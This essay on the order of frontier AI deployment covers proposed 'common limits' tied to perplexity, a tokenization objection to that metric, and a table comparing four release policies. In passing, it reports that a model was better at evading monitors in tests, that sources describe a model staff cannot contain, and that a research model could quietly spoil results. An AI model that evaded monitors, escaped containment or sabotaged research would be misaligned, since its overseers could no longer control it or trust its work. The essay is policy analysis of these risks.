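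The number of sources makes it likely that the worry is widespread, but outsiders can't tell how the reporter found them or which tests they meant. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios included no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first. The claim about hidden reasoning has some support on the record, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. But that result falls far short of showing that nobody can contain the model.

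An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and also said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use. METR had said much the same in 2025. Anthropic's statement is also a concession, because a developer that accepts it can't answer a safety concern merely by pointing out that the public doesn't have the model.

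Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), asked developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to agree on "common limits" that none of them would cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. These limits would apply whether or not a model ever reached the public. He also wanted developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time anyone first uses a model, which would include use by staff. In September he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

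Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction. He expects new and possibly transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to roughly 0.68–0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. A shared measure would let companies agree on where to stop before they know which dangerous ability to test for.

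Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Companies could fix this by measuring log-perplexity per character on the same text.

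Settling what a company must achieve before it goes past a limit would be harder. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

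### Four policies compared

A company planning a new frontier model could choose among four policies. It could train the model and have staff use it first. It could give the public a restricted version before staff use the model for AI research. It could ban internal use until the model had passed strict tests in isolation. Or it could decide not to train the model.

| Risk | Internal use first | Early limited public release | Strict testing before internal use | No training |
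|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Remains, and the thief gains a long lead | Remains, with a shorter lead | Remains during the tests | None from this model |
| Spoiled safety research or a flawed successor | High if staff begin with AI research | Lower at first, because AI research comes later | Lower if the tests can reveal the problem | None from this model |
| Concentration of power | Grows with the delay | Lower | Low during the tests, then depends on how soon the public gets access | Low, unless a rival trains a similar model |
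| Unknown faults in ordinary use | Staff meet them first | Members of the public meet them early | Tests catch some, and the first users meet the rest | None from this model |
| Misuse by outsiders | Low until release, barring theft | Depends on the filters | Low until release, barring theft | None from this model |
| Lost benefits | The public waits | Small | Staff and public both wait | Everyone goes without |

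Supporters of internal use can fairly reply that it has found real faults, as it did when OpenAI gave staff its long-running model. A company that relied only on isolated tests would have learned of these faults later, perhaps from its customers.

Early release also exposes more people to the same unknown fault. In the earlier example, 3,000 staff each do 20 tasks a day and 1.2 billion members of the public each do 10 a week. Suppose the model fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks, and the company needs three days to notice and stop it. Staff would experience about two failures in that time. A release to 1 per cent of the public would cause about 500, and a full release about 51,000. The staff's two failures might easily go unnoticed, so a small public trial would reveal the fault more reliably, but its failures would affect people who probably didn't know they were in a trial.

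This reply works best for faults that are easy to notice. When a coding assistant deletes files or a chatbot gives bad advice, someone can see the damage, so it makes sense for staff to use such systems first. The reply is much weaker for a model used mainly for AI research, because staff can use it for weeks without any sign that it has spoiled a result. The AI Futures post draws a similar distinction in its footnotes. It accepts that internal use can help a company judge whether a model is aligned, but recommends starting with lower-stakes work than AI research. If a model can automate most or all of that research, the post recommends that companies release it publicly before using it for that purpose.

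The order is sensible up to the last step. A company could start with isolated tests, then give a model internal work that people can check and undo. But releasing a model that can automate AI research would also give that ability to every rival with enough computing power, and the post's plan relies on filters to prevent this. Until somebody shows that those filters work, it seems safer to give such a model to outside safety researchers first, even though the public would learn less.

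The unnamed sources describe a model that staff can't reliably contain even in tests. For such a model, the choice between internal and public use hardly matters, because either would put outsiders at risk. Further tests would too, unless the company had a much stronger sandbox. The AI Futures post suggests that a company perhaps shouldn't train such a model at all. A company that waits can still train it later, but once it does, it has to keep guarding the weights.

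A company has to decide whether to hold back before it has a model to examine, and forecasts of a new model's abilities are still rough. If it holds back alone, a rival may train a similar model a few months later. Pachocki's common limits would address both problems if companies could agree on them. In the meantime, the policy most within a single company's power is to keep a new model out of AI research until it has a record in work where failures are easy to see. This would be a large sacrifice, because AI research is the use that companies value most.
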